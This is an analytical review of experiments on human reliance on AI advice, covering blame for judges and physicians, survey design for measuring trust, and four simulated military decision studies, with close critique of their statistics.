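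The researchers predicted that people would blame the judge less for following the algorithm and more for rejecting it. In two samples of 923 and 1,842 people, respondents blamed the judge slightly more in both cases than when the judge had decided alone, by about 9 percent of the scale for following the algorithm and about 6 percent for rejecting it. Those two increases did not differ significantly, and it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result.

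In a further experiment with 1,423 respondents, blame did not differ significantly between a judge who decided alone, one who followed the algorithm and one who rejected it. But when the judge had rejected the algorithm's advice, the respondents who trusted experts most assigned about 33 percent more blame than those who trusted them least. When the judge had followed it, some respondents seemed to object that the judge should have exercised more independent judgment, though Ozer and colleagues warn that this part of the analysis isn't very robust.

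These experiments are good evidence against the claim that an algorithm gives a judge political cover with the general public. Judges may still fear blame, because they may be wrong about what the public thinks or may worry more about a newspaper, a party official or a colleague. The experiments also cover only one kind of mistake, a release that ends in a death.

Evidence from medicine suggests the opposite. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment that gave 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which a physician accepts or rejects an AI's treatment advice and the patient is harmed. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarises the American experiments as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians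 liable for rejecting AI recommendations.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants saw radiologists as more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. According to Penn State, mock jurors in related research were less likely to find radiologists liable if they had agreed with the AI, and telling jurors the AI's error rate also reduced perceived liability.

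The difference may arise because the studies asked different questions. A juror in a malpractice case decides whether a doctor met a professional standard, and a problem looks easy to spot if an AI spotted it. Ozer and colleagues asked about blame for a judge, whose job is to exercise personal judgment, as some of their respondents said. Nobody has tested this explanation by asking the same questions about both professions in one experiment, so it remains a guess. Until someone does, findings about blame in court shouldn't be applied to hospitals, or vice versa.

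Physicians interviewed in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were wary of the legal risk when their own assessment did not match an AI's recommendation. But one psychiatrist expected doctors to be blamed even if they trusted the AI. A physician who thinks that way has no reason to think that following the AI would protect them.

A game can measure both the fear of blame and the blame itself by having participants predict how an observer will rate them for each possible choice, then having real observers rate them. Almog came close to this by rehiring workers to rate other workers' records, with pay that depended only on how accurate a matched worker would be in the next job. The raters still marked people down for relying on the AI. On average, adopting three more of its recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than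 giving one wrong answer. The workers who had avoided the AI when someone was watching were therefore right to expect lower ratings for using it, although the raters were wrong to penalize its use.

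## What surveys add and what they cannot show

Fear of blame is one of many motives that choices alone don't reveal. A log of decisions shows that a participant followed a wrong recommendation, but not what the participant expected to happen after an override. Researchers have to ask participants about such motives and expectations. They add questions before or after a game, replace the game with a description of a situation, or invite people to explain their decisions in their own words.

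### Questions before and after a game

Surveying participants before a game can record what they expect, such as whether anyone would blame them for a failed override, without their results influencing the answer. Surveying them afterwards can reveal opinions and suspicions that never changed their choices.

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected ratings of this kind, most often of confidence or trust. The reviewers warn that such ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately. A person can trust a system highly because it agrees with them, or distrust a system they have to use anyway.

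Players of the drilling game practically ignored the worst adviser. In the exit survey, they rated their agreement with eight statements from 1 to 5, and the median totals for the three advisers differed by less than 5 points out of 40. High totals were more common for the better advisers, but most totals were a middling 20 to 30. Solans and colleagues conclude that users may not be able to detect a malfunctioning system.

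That is hard to accept given the clicks, since players who stop following an adviser have presumably noticed something. The survey statements may be at fault. Two of them cover how quickly the algorithm works and whether the player likes using it, and a player could agree with both even if the adviser's suggestions were useless. Most players scored about 24, which is the score for choosing the neutral answer every time. The survey also came after all three maps, so players may have struggled to remember which adviser was which.

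Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a mismatch in the other direction, with people rating an assistant more harshly than their choices implied. In their first experiment, students discussed five reasoning questions with a language model told to argue for a particular answer. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations, and the students learned the right answer after each. In the fifth, it still persuaded 61 percent of them. Yet when asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, their average rating was 2.5 out of 7.

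The students were less inconsistent than they may seem. The researchers had chosen a fifth question that each student was very unsure about, and they estimated that about 40 percent would have switched answers by chance. A person can sensibly plan not to use an adviser again and still accept its argument on a question they know nothing about.

The same exit survey showed how students explained the model's errors, which their choices could not. Students who had the always-wrong model knew that it was often wrong, but they rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). Either suspicion would lead to the same override, but someone who suspects deception also has reason to report the system.

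Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, compared what people say they want from an adviser with how they use its advice. Their 216 participants judged whether patients had heart disease and whether football teams had won at home, using 12 facts about each case. Whenever a participant's first answer differed from that of an AI that used only six of the facts, the participant saw the AI's answer. About half the participants could choose how those six facts were selected. They chose an expert and an algorithm together 48 percent of the time, an expert alone 32 percent and an algorithm alone 20 percent. The researchers assigned each of the other participants one of these three methods.

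Participants switched to the AI's answer in 45 percent of disagreements. Neither the method of selection nor being able to choose it made a significant difference, but the estimates are imprecise enough that people might still have followed the combined method roughly ten percentage points more often than the algorithm.

This mismatch doesn't make the participants irrational either. The six facts, and therefore the advice, were the same under every method, and participants could see which facts the AI was using, so they could judge the advice on its merits. Their preference was also about how the developers had built the adviser, which matters less than whether to have an AI adviser at all. But Kornowicz and Thommes cite a similar result from Rabinovitch and colleagues, whose participants said they preferred a human adviser to an algorithm but used the advice of both equally.

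One self-report in the experiment did predict behaviour. Before seeing any advice, participants rated their confidence in each first answer from 0 to 100, and they were about half a percentage point less likely to switch for each additional point of confidence. Confidence was probably a better guide than the preference question because it was about the specific decision rather than advisers in general.

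General ratings of trust sometimes predict adherence too. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust in the AI and following its advice, so trust accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in adherence. But the correlations within separate groups of participants are negative, from −0.17 to −0.35. These results can both be true if the groups differed greatly in their average trust and adherence, but then the overall correlation is little help in judging whether a more trusting individual follows more advice.

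### Survey experiments in place of a game

A survey experiment can present hundreds of professionals with a situation that would be too rare, expensive or sensitive to stage. The researcher can change a single detail, such as a name, and keep everything else the same. Researchers have used the method to study blame (Ozer and colleagues) and the military decisions of cadets. However, nobody suffers if respondents choose badly.

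*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three such experiments in the Netherlands. Respondents acted as board members of a secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers, so ordinary citizens could plausibly face this decision.

A table showed each teacher's predicted performance score, which was 4, 6 or 8 out of 10, and a personnel officer's short written evaluation, which was positive, mixed or negative. Half the respondents read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and half that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95 percent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the negative evaluation, so respondents had to decide which source to follow. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc counted a respondent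 as following the score if they let the lowest-scoring teacher go.

The second and third studies also varied that teacher's surname. Some respondents saw a typical Dutch name and others saw "El Amrani", a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The table gives the share of respondents who followed the score. The figures for surnames include only respondents of Dutch descent.

| | Study 1: 605 citizens | Study 2: 904 citizens | Study 3: 1,345 civil servants |
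|---|---|---|---|
| Score from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score from consultants | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Teacher with a Dutch name | not tested | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Teacher with a Moroccan name | not tested | 12.3% | 5.0% |

The researchers expected automation bias to make people follow the algorithm more often than they followed the consultants. But in the first two studies combined, 11.1 percent followed the algorithm and 10.5 percent followed the consultants, a difference well within chance. About four in five respondents let the teacher with the worst written evaluation go. Between 7 and 11 percent chose the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. Some of them may have weighed both sources, but others probably clicked carelessly, and careless clicks would also account for some of the 11 percent who appeared to follow the score.

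These results are hard to compare with those from the flight simulator, where students had to check gauges while keeping a target aligned. In the school experiment, the contrary evidence was in the next column, which left little opportunity for inattention, and inattention may be a large part of automation bias in a cockpit. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc offer another, compatible explanation, that pilots are used to reliable automation while most of their respondents had little experience of algorithms in government.

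The scenario also has no right answer. Respondents knew the score was 95 percent accurate but knew nothing about the personnel officer's accuracy, so those who overrode the score may have relied on it too little. The experiment measures adherence but can't show whether it was appropriate.

In the second study, respondents were more likely to follow a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. The evidence is suggestive but weak. About 47 of 383 respondents followed the low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name, compared with 35 of 409 in the other group. This difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which the researchers had planned in advance. Most of it arose when the advice came from consultants (12.9 against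 6.2 percent). When the advice came from the algorithm, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 percent. The contrast between consultants and the algorithm could be due to chance, but the study gives little direct evidence of selective adherence to an algorithm.

The civil servants in the third study answered the survey in February 2021, the month after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm, with nationality as one of its inputs, to pick out benefit claims for closer checks. Officials wrongly accused many families of fraud, often those with a migration background, and ordered some to repay tens of thousands of euros.

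The civil servants followed the algorithm's advice significantly less often than the consultants', and they were significantly less likely to let the low-scoring teacher go if that teacher had a Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and to faulty algorithms. As this explanation predicts, the gap between algorithm and consultants was smaller among the 498 who said they had not known that public bodies used algorithms. It was 6.9 percent for the algorithm against 8.8 percent for the consultants, which was no longer statistically significant, but a gap is also harder to detect in a smaller group.

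The civil servants may instead have given the answer they thought looked best. The survey was anonymous, but the invitation came from a panel linked to the government, at a time when discrimination by officials was national news. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider this explanation plausible but less likely. They can't tell from their data, because they had no survey of civil servants from before the scandal. A game with many decisions would make it harder for participants to make themselves look good, since no single choice would reveal a pattern.

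*Trusting AI* (2025) describes a survey that comes closer to a game. Its 147 participants saw nine still scenes from Pac-Man, Minesweeper and a football penalty shoot-out. They chose a move for each scene after seeing a plain prediction, such as the path a ghost would probably take, then chose again when the same scene showed the prediction's uncertainty. Thicker arrows marked likelier paths in Pac-Man, fainter colours marked less certain squares in Minesweeper, and brighter shades of green marked better shots in the penalty scenes.

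A third of the participants changed their move in more than half of the scenes. Changes were most common in the penalty scenes (56 percent) and least common in Minesweeper (11 percent). But each game displayed uncertainty in its own way, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the display from the effect of the game. The plain version also always came first, and nobody saw a plain scene twice, so some participants might have changed their minds simply because they had a second look.

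The paper reports that trust rose for 48 percent of participants and fell for 52 percent. The second figure must include people whose trust stayed the same, because the median change among participants with a positive attitude to AI was zero. On a ten-point scale, trust rose by an average of 0.39 points among participants with a negative attitude and 0.05 among those with a positive one. But a regression in the same paper links positive attitudes to rising trust, so the survey is weak support for using such displays to win over sceptics.

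The scenes were static, so a bad choice never led to a ghost catching the player. The survey can show that a display changes what people say they would do, but not whether it would improve their play. The researchers also had to exclude many of the 277 participants, 86 for failing checks, 36 for finishing in under nine minutes and eight for leaving questions blank.

### Reasons in people's own words

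Open questions and interviews can reveal reasons the researcher didn't think to list. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), think-aloud sessions and interviews showed that students trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more. The students complained of invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. The paper attributes their reliance to social factors that made AI easier to turn to than a human expert. A rating scale for trust would have recorded the complaints but not this explanation. However, the study was about whom students choose to consult, so it doesn't show that they followed advice they thought was wrong.

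A short written answer can also reveal how someone reached a decision. One participant in *Show me the evidence* wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If the check confirmed the claim, the log would record adherence, as it would for someone who had accepted the claim without checking it.

In the third Dutch study, one in three civil servants mentioned the benefits scandal when asked for an example of algorithms in government. Without those answers, the researchers could only have guessed that respondents had it in mind. But the answers don't show that the scandal changed anyone's decision. People often can't tell what influenced them, and may think of an explanation only when asked.

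Open answers are most useful for sorting people who followed a wrong recommendation. "I assumed it had more data" suggests persuasion, while "I didn't want to be the one who went against it" suggests reluctance. Many answers will be harder to classify. When two of Jones's team independently labelled the tactics in their study's conversations, their agreement was between 0.48 and 0.86 for most categories, but only 0.36 for misleading statements, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Anyone sorting reasons should use at least two coders, hide from them whether the recommendation was right, and publish how often they agreed.

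### Wording the questions

The drilling game's exit survey includes a leading question. Players rated their agreement with a single item stating that "The tool is very reliable" and that they could count on it to be correct all the time. The item is worded in the tool's favour and combines two claims. A player who found the tool usually but not always right has no accurate way to respond. Seven of the survey's eight statements favour the system, so players who tend to agree with statements will appear to trust it.

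A better version would be: "Of the 25 cells the system suggested on this map, how many do you think held more oil than the map's average cell?" The question covers one point and doesn't hint at an answer. It also has a correct answer, so the experimenter can tell whether players overrated the system.

Questions about reluctance need even more care. "Did you follow the recommendation even though you knew it was wrong?" asks people to admit to something foolish and reveals that the recommendation was wrong. "Did you think it was wrong?" is milder but still suggests there was an error. A better question is, "When you chose, did you think the recommended answer was right, think it was wrong, or not consider it?" The last option lets participants who weren't paying attention answer honestly. Researchers can then ask separately for the main reason for the choice. Where one mistake is much worse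 than the other, participants should instead give the probability that the recommended answer was right.

### Placing the questions

Asking participants about errors, bias or trust before the game can make them wary. In *Trusting AI*, participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI before the first scene and rated their trust after every move. No group played without these questions, so their effect on the moves is unknown. The researchers also told participants that the predictions were as reliable as everyday ones such as weather forecasts, and acknowledge that this may have set a starting level of trust.

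Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked respondents only after the decision whether they had noticed where the score came from and what they knew about algorithms in government. Jones and colleagues asked for a reason with every answer but saved their questions about error and deception for the end. They told everyone at the start that the adviser might not always be correct. Kornowicz and Thommes gave a similar warning and added that the aim was to be right, not to agree with the AI. Such warnings may lower adherence overall, but comparisons between groups stay fair if everyone reads the same words.

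If a survey is given after the game, players whose adviser has just failed may report a lower opinion of AI than they held before playing. An experimenter who needs to know their earlier attitudes can more safely ask about them several days before the game, among questions on other subjects.

The hardest choice is when to ask participants what they thought of a particular recommendation. Asking after every trial can change how they play, but if they are asked only at the end, they have to reconstruct what they thought. Showing them the original screen again helps them remember, but it doesn't prevent what they learned later from affecting their answers.

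In a game of 24 trials, a reasonable compromise is to ask participants after six of the trials whether they thought the recommendation was wrong. The six should be chosen at random from trials with right and wrong recommendations alike, and the question should always come before the participant learns the outcome, so that being asked doesn't signal an error. A second group should get the question only once, without warning, after the final trial. Their answers can't have influenced any of their choices, but this method needs many people. If the group has 400 participants, the last recommendation is wrong for half of them, and 40 percent of that half follow it, the experimenter has 80 answers from people who followed a wrong recommendation. If a quarter of the 80 say they had thought it was wrong, the margin of error on that quarter would be about 9.5 percentage points.

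## Results from simulated military decisions

Four research teams have used simulated military decisions to study how people respond to AI advice, and their results seem to contradict each other. American students and online participants usually gave up their own judgment when a robot disagreed with it. Cadets at the United States Military Academy rarely followed an AI's wrong advice. Israeli military personnel approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from an AI than when it came from people. AI labels had no detectable effect on whether officer cadets in Australia fired.

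The teams chose different participants, tasks and kinds of advice. They also used the terms "automation bias" and "algorithm aversion" for different measurements, which accounts for part of the contradiction. None tested a system in service, so the results describe how people treat advice they believe comes from an AI and do not measure the quality of real systems.

### Random advice about drone strikes

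*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with 135 undergraduates and one with 423 American adults online. Participants flew a simulated drone to 12 destinations. At each one, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or ally.

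The participant chose "enemy" or "ally" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then agreed in half of the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of whether the participant was right. The participant identified the target again, gave a second confidence rating, heard another comment from the robot and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had said that it could make mistakes and that the decision was the participant's. The participant never learned whether they had been right.

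The researchers wanted participants to take the task seriously, so they showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so that refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67.3 percent in the second. They almost never changed it when the robot agreed. Their first identifications were right 72.1 percent of the time in the first experiment and 65.0 percent in the second, but accuracy fell to 53.8 and 41.3 percent after the robot disagreed.

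The university's press release, UC Merced's *Study* (2024), rounds this to a fall in people's accuracy from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. But the lower figures cover only the trials on which the robot disagreed. Across all trials, final accuracy was about 63 percent in the first experiment and 53 percent in the second, so advice that contained no information still caused a large loss.

Participants did not give way blindly. The averages from the first experiment imply that when the robot contradicted them, they gave up about 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones. (The same calculation for the second experiment gives 70 and 62 percent. That is hard to square with the paper's finding that people there also held on to right answers more often, so one of the published averages may be off.)

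Holbrook and colleagues describe the participants as dramatically disposed to overtrust AI, and suggest that participants might have inferred from the constant disagreement that the robot was faulty. Twelve trials gave them little chance to do so. In the first experiment, the robot disagreed with people on six trials in 12. A robot that was right 85 percent of the time, with errors independent of theirs, would have disagreed on roughly four, and would have disagreed on six or more by chance about one time in five.

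In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. Someone who believes the robot is better at the task should usually switch to its answer when they disagree. The participants' mistake was thinking the robot was competent, and the experiment gave them almost no way to correct it.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. Online, people changed their identification in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a humanoid, 68.9 percent with a talking machine and 65.1 percent with a machine that gave its answers in a text box. The robot's conversation, which included thanking people for changing their minds, can therefore explain only a small part of the effect.

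### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public on the same task. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public group came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries and included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten trials with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the first five, they could see enough to work out the answer. The last five were harder, and some hid one of the three features completely.

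After giving a first answer, participants received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could revise their answer. The experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong. On about one trial in nine, participants received no advice and could not revise their answer.

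The cadets were much less likely than the public to follow wrong advice from the AI. Kahn and colleagues estimate from a statistical model that, when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it on 8.3 percent of trials and the public on 18.2 percent. They also report lower figures for the easier trials, 3.9 percent for cadets and 9.0 percent for the public, but these appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those on which the advice was right.

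The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, about what guessing would give. Many members of the public therefore had little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. The gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

Kahn and colleagues define algorithm aversion as rejecting correct advice, and report nearly equal rates for cadets (44.4 percent) and the public (45.1 percent). These figures are hard to accept as measures of aversion because they too are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice. Only about half of those trials had correct advice, so the figures would mean that participants rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations.

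This is probably because the count includes people who answered correctly at the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed. If so, it doesn't measure how often either group rejected correct advice. The researchers warn that keeping a first answer may reflect confidence in it rather than distrust of the AI.

The cadets switched to the adviser's answer more often when it was described as well tested (8.5 percent of trials) than when it was not (4.6 percent). Whether it was described as an AI or a person made no significant difference (6.5 and 6.1 percent). Neither description significantly affected how often the public switched.

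Kahn and colleagues interpret this as cadets matching their trust to the evidence for the system's quality. This habit is sensible, but it did not help them here because the experimenters had assigned the descriptions without regard to accuracy.

### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting system

Press reports about Gospel and Lavender, two systems Israel has used to generate targets in Gaza, raised the fear that officers would approve whatever an AI proposed. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested this fear with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers recreated the interface and functions of a real targeting system. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the planned study as an experimental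 survey in which personnel would assess intelligence about targets, supplied by either an AI or human analysts.

Shereshevsky (2026), *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the gap between the two sources. A reader who summarised the paper in a comment on Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, says that the scenarios in the second experiment came with three pieces of source data, and that men, conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

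Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias. In this design, that means participants did not defer to an AI more than to a person. The team compared responses to AI and human recommendations, not to right and wrong ones, so the result does not show whether participants caught the AI's mistakes. An officer might trust analysts more than the AI and still approve most of the AI's bad targets.

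In Holbrook's drone experiments, people deferred to a robot offering random advice, but there was no human adviser for comparison, so the experiments can't show whether a person would have been less persuasive. These American results and the Israeli ones could both be true of the same people.

Participants may have been no more averse to the AI when collateral damage was high, even though the gap was larger. Suppose an officer thinks a human analyst's identification of a target is 90 percent likely to be right and the AI's is 80 percent likely. The officer requires at least 70 percent confidence in the identification to approve a strike that threatens few civilians, and at least 85 percent if it threatens many. The officer would then approve both strikes when few civilians are at risk, but only the one based on the analyst's identification when many are. The officer's lower confidence in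 the AI is the same in both cases, but it changes the decision only when many civilians are at risk.

Extra detail would close the gap in this example if it raised the officer's confidence in the AI's identification above 85 percent. According to the paper's abstract, explanations led people to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. But in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people who saw more of a system's workings became more willing to follow it whether it was right or wrong. Closing the gap between the AI and the analysts is an improvement only if the additional strikes people approve are justified.

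### Image labels in a shoot-or-not task

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested software that labels people and objects on a screen. An earlier pilot had explored how such labels might influence moral decisions on the battlefield, and the researchers concluded that they needed tighter control over other influences. In 2024 they ran a first round of new experiments with 54 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy and a second with 27 others.

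Each participant played a gunner with a remote weapon, protecting colleagues 500 metres away. In one set of clips, a stranger in civilian or military clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera and approached one of the colleagues. In the other set, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Each clip had a correct label, an incorrect label or none. Participants moved a crosshair with the mouse and clicked to shoot.

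The labels did not significantly affect participants' choices. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues limit this conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident in what they can see for themselves.

The labels also classified objects and people without recommending whether to shoot. Participants had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, which a label could not establish, and their briefing warned that civilians in the area carried weapons. A participant could believe a false label and still have good reason not to shoot, or notice that it was false and shoot because of how the stranger behaved. The experiment therefore tests how information from an AI influences people more than it tests their willingness to override an AI.

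The experiments were also small. Each participant judged 12 clips. If a third of the clips had wrong labels and a third had none, the first round produced 216 decisions of each kind. Even if those decisions were independent and participants fired about half the time, the difference in firing rates would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points in the first round and 13 in the second. The margins would be smaller if nearly everyone made the same choice, as people may in clear-cut clips, but the experiments could still have missed a moderate effect.

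The researchers changed the clips between rounds because of the first round's results. The two groups also differed significantly in year of study, experience of similar scenarios and whether they had taken a course in military ethics. A difference between the rounds would therefore be hard to attribute to the new clips.

### The four studies compared

| Study | Participants | Decision | Source of advice | How often it was wrong | Main result |
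|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 undergraduates; 423 US adults online | Enemy or ally, from memory; then fire or withdraw | Robot that agreed or disagreed at random | Half the time | People changed their identification in 58% and 67% of disagreements |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 West Point cadets; 702 young members of the public | Friendly or enemy aircraft | AI or human analyst, described as well tested or still in testing | About half the time | Cadets followed 8% of the AI's wrong advice on easier trials, the public 18% |
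| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve a strike or not | Replica targeting system or human analysts | Compared by source, not by correctness | Fewer approvals with AI, above all at high expected civilian harm; more detail closed the gap |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 54 and 27 Australian officer cadets | Shoot or not | Mock labels on video | Half of the labels across the set of clips | No significant effect of labels |

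The percentages for the drone and aircraft tasks have different denominators. The drone figures cover only trials in which the robot contradicted the participant. The aircraft figures cover all the easier trials with wrong AI advice, including those in which the participant had already made the same mistake and so could not switch to the AI's answer.

Adjusting for how often the AI's wrong advice contradicted people's first answers narrows the difference but does not remove it. If those first answers were as accurate on the easier aircraft trials as in practice, the wrong advice contradicted cadets about 77 percent of the time and the public about 52 percent. The cadets would then have given up about 11 percent of the right answers that the AI contradicted, and the public about 35 percent. The figure for the first drone experiment was about 53 percent.

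### How often the advice was wrong

About half of the advice was wrong in the drone, aircraft and shooting studies, so the frequency of errors can't explain why their results disagree. The studies differed greatly in what participants could learn about the errors. In the shooting study, a false label appeared beside the object it described, and on the easier aircraft trials people could check the advice against a guide. In the drone task, the evidence disappeared from the screen before the robot spoke, so participants could not check its advice.

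None of these three studies varied the error rate, so they can't show how people would treat a more reliable system. Advice that is wrong half the time on a two-option question is useless and best ignored. To test whether people rely on advice appropriately, an experiment also needs trials in which the advice is usually worth following.

### Ambiguity and training

The results fit the idea that people defer to the robot when their own evidence is weak. Holbrook and colleagues used a pilot test to make the drone task difficult but not hopeless, and participants' average confidence in their first answers was about 55 out of 100. In the first experiment, initial confidence was about 66 among those who kept their answer after the robot disagreed and about 49 among those who changed it. The second experiment showed nearly the same pattern. This is only a correlation, since the researchers did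 not assign people to be confident or unsure, but we would expect it if people were weighing the robot's opinion against their own.

The aircraft experiment comes closer to testing ambiguity directly, because the same people saw both easier and harder images. But the harder images always came last, so practice or fatigue could explain a change. Kahn and colleagues also excluded the harder trials from their analysis of errors, because participants could not always verify the advice in those trials.

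Kahn and colleagues favour training as the explanation for the cadets' results, though they say they can't prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military decision-making. The cadets knew more about AI than the public group, and on balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed.

But the two groups also differed in nationality, sex and survey year, and ChatGPT became popular between 2022 and 2025. The model adjusts for sex but not for nationality, and it could not separate the effect of year from that of group because each group took part in only one year. Once the researchers had accounted for group, neither knowledge and experience of AI nor general attitudes towards it significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. This counts against the idea that training helped the cadets by teaching them about AI. If training did help,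 it may have done so by improving their skill at the task or their care under time pressure.

The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the experiment's findings, since the researchers did not train anyone. In the article, Horowitz says that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

Across the studies, the participants with military training also had the less ambiguous tasks. The Australian and West Point cadets could often see the answer, while the civilians in the drone experiments had to rely on memory. Giving both kinds of task to both cadets and civilians would help separate the effects of training and ambiguity. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would also have to assign it at random.

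### Advice to strike and advice to hold fire

People may resist advice to kill more than advice to hold back. The drone experiments provide direct evidence of this because the robot gave both kinds of advice. Participants who first said "ally" were less likely to change their minds than those who first said "enemy". On the published estimates, the odds of keeping the first identification were about 1.6 times as high in both experiments when it was "ally". The odds of firing or withdrawing in line with the first identification were more than twice as high when it was "ally".

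This difference can't explain why the drone participants deferred so much overall, since they often deferred whether the AI recommended a strike or advised against one. It could matter more in the Israeli study, where participants decided whether to approve strikes. If people are readier to accept an AI's advice when it calls for restraint, they will seem more averse to AI in an experiment about approving strikes than in one that also includes recommendations to call strikes off. The comparison with human analysts shows that a general reluctance to strike can't be the whole explanation, but participants may still have been especially reluctant to strike when an AI recommended it.

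Approving a strike may also require a moral judgment that identifying a target does not. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often questioned whether a machine understood morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, though people who did so might not describe themselves that way. The drone participants had to remember a symbol, and people might understandably trust a machine more with that than with deciding how many civilian deaths are acceptable in striking a target.

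### Realism

The most realistic system, the Israeli replica, produced aversion, while the drone task, which its designers say bears no resemblance to real military procedures, produced the most deference. Realism may have made people more sceptical, but the Israeli participants were also military personnel, made a different decision and had a human source to compare with the AI. No team gave comparable people the same decision in both a realistic and an unrealistic form.

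The drone experiments varied how lifelike the robot adviser was, which does not make the decision itself more lifelike. The Israeli experiments varied how much information the system displayed, which is one feature of a realistic interface. The gap closed in those experiments, which suggests that a bare recommendation can make people look more averse to AI than they would be with the detail a working system might supply.

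### Whether any of them measured reluctance

None of the four studies establishes that people were reluctant to override the advice, because none shows that they followed advice they still believed was wrong. The aircraft experiment recorded an answer before and after the advice, but did not separately record what cadets believed after it. A cadet who switched to a wrong answer may have been persuaded or hurried. *Black Box Warfare* instead found reluctance to approve strikes on an AI's recommendation. The Australian team asked open questions after the session, but the labels had not noticeably changed anyone's choice, so there was little deference to explain.

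Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe *moral buffering*, a possible motive for reluctance in which people defer to a system because sharing responsibility with it makes guilt easier to bear. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a related worry, that personnel who can blame their technology will take less care to prevent mistakes. The drone, aircraft and shooting experiments did not vary who would take the blame, so they can't be used to judge how strong this motive is.

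The drone experiments come closest to measuring reluctance, because participants identified the target again after hearing the robot and then decided separately whether to fire or withdraw. In the first experiment, the final identification matched the robot's in 58.3 percent of disagreements, and the decision to fire or withdraw followed its advice in 61.9 percent. Participants therefore acted as the robot advised after making the opposite identification in at least 3.6 percent of disagreements. In the second experiment, the two figures were 67.3 and 66.7 percent, so the averages do not show whether any such cases occurred.

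Even the 3.6 percent may not reflect reluctance to override the robot. The robot repeated its objection between the identification and the decision, which may have changed some people's minds. Others may have said "enemy" without much confidence and then withdrawn to avoid the risk of killing civilians, which would look like obedience because the robot had said "ally".

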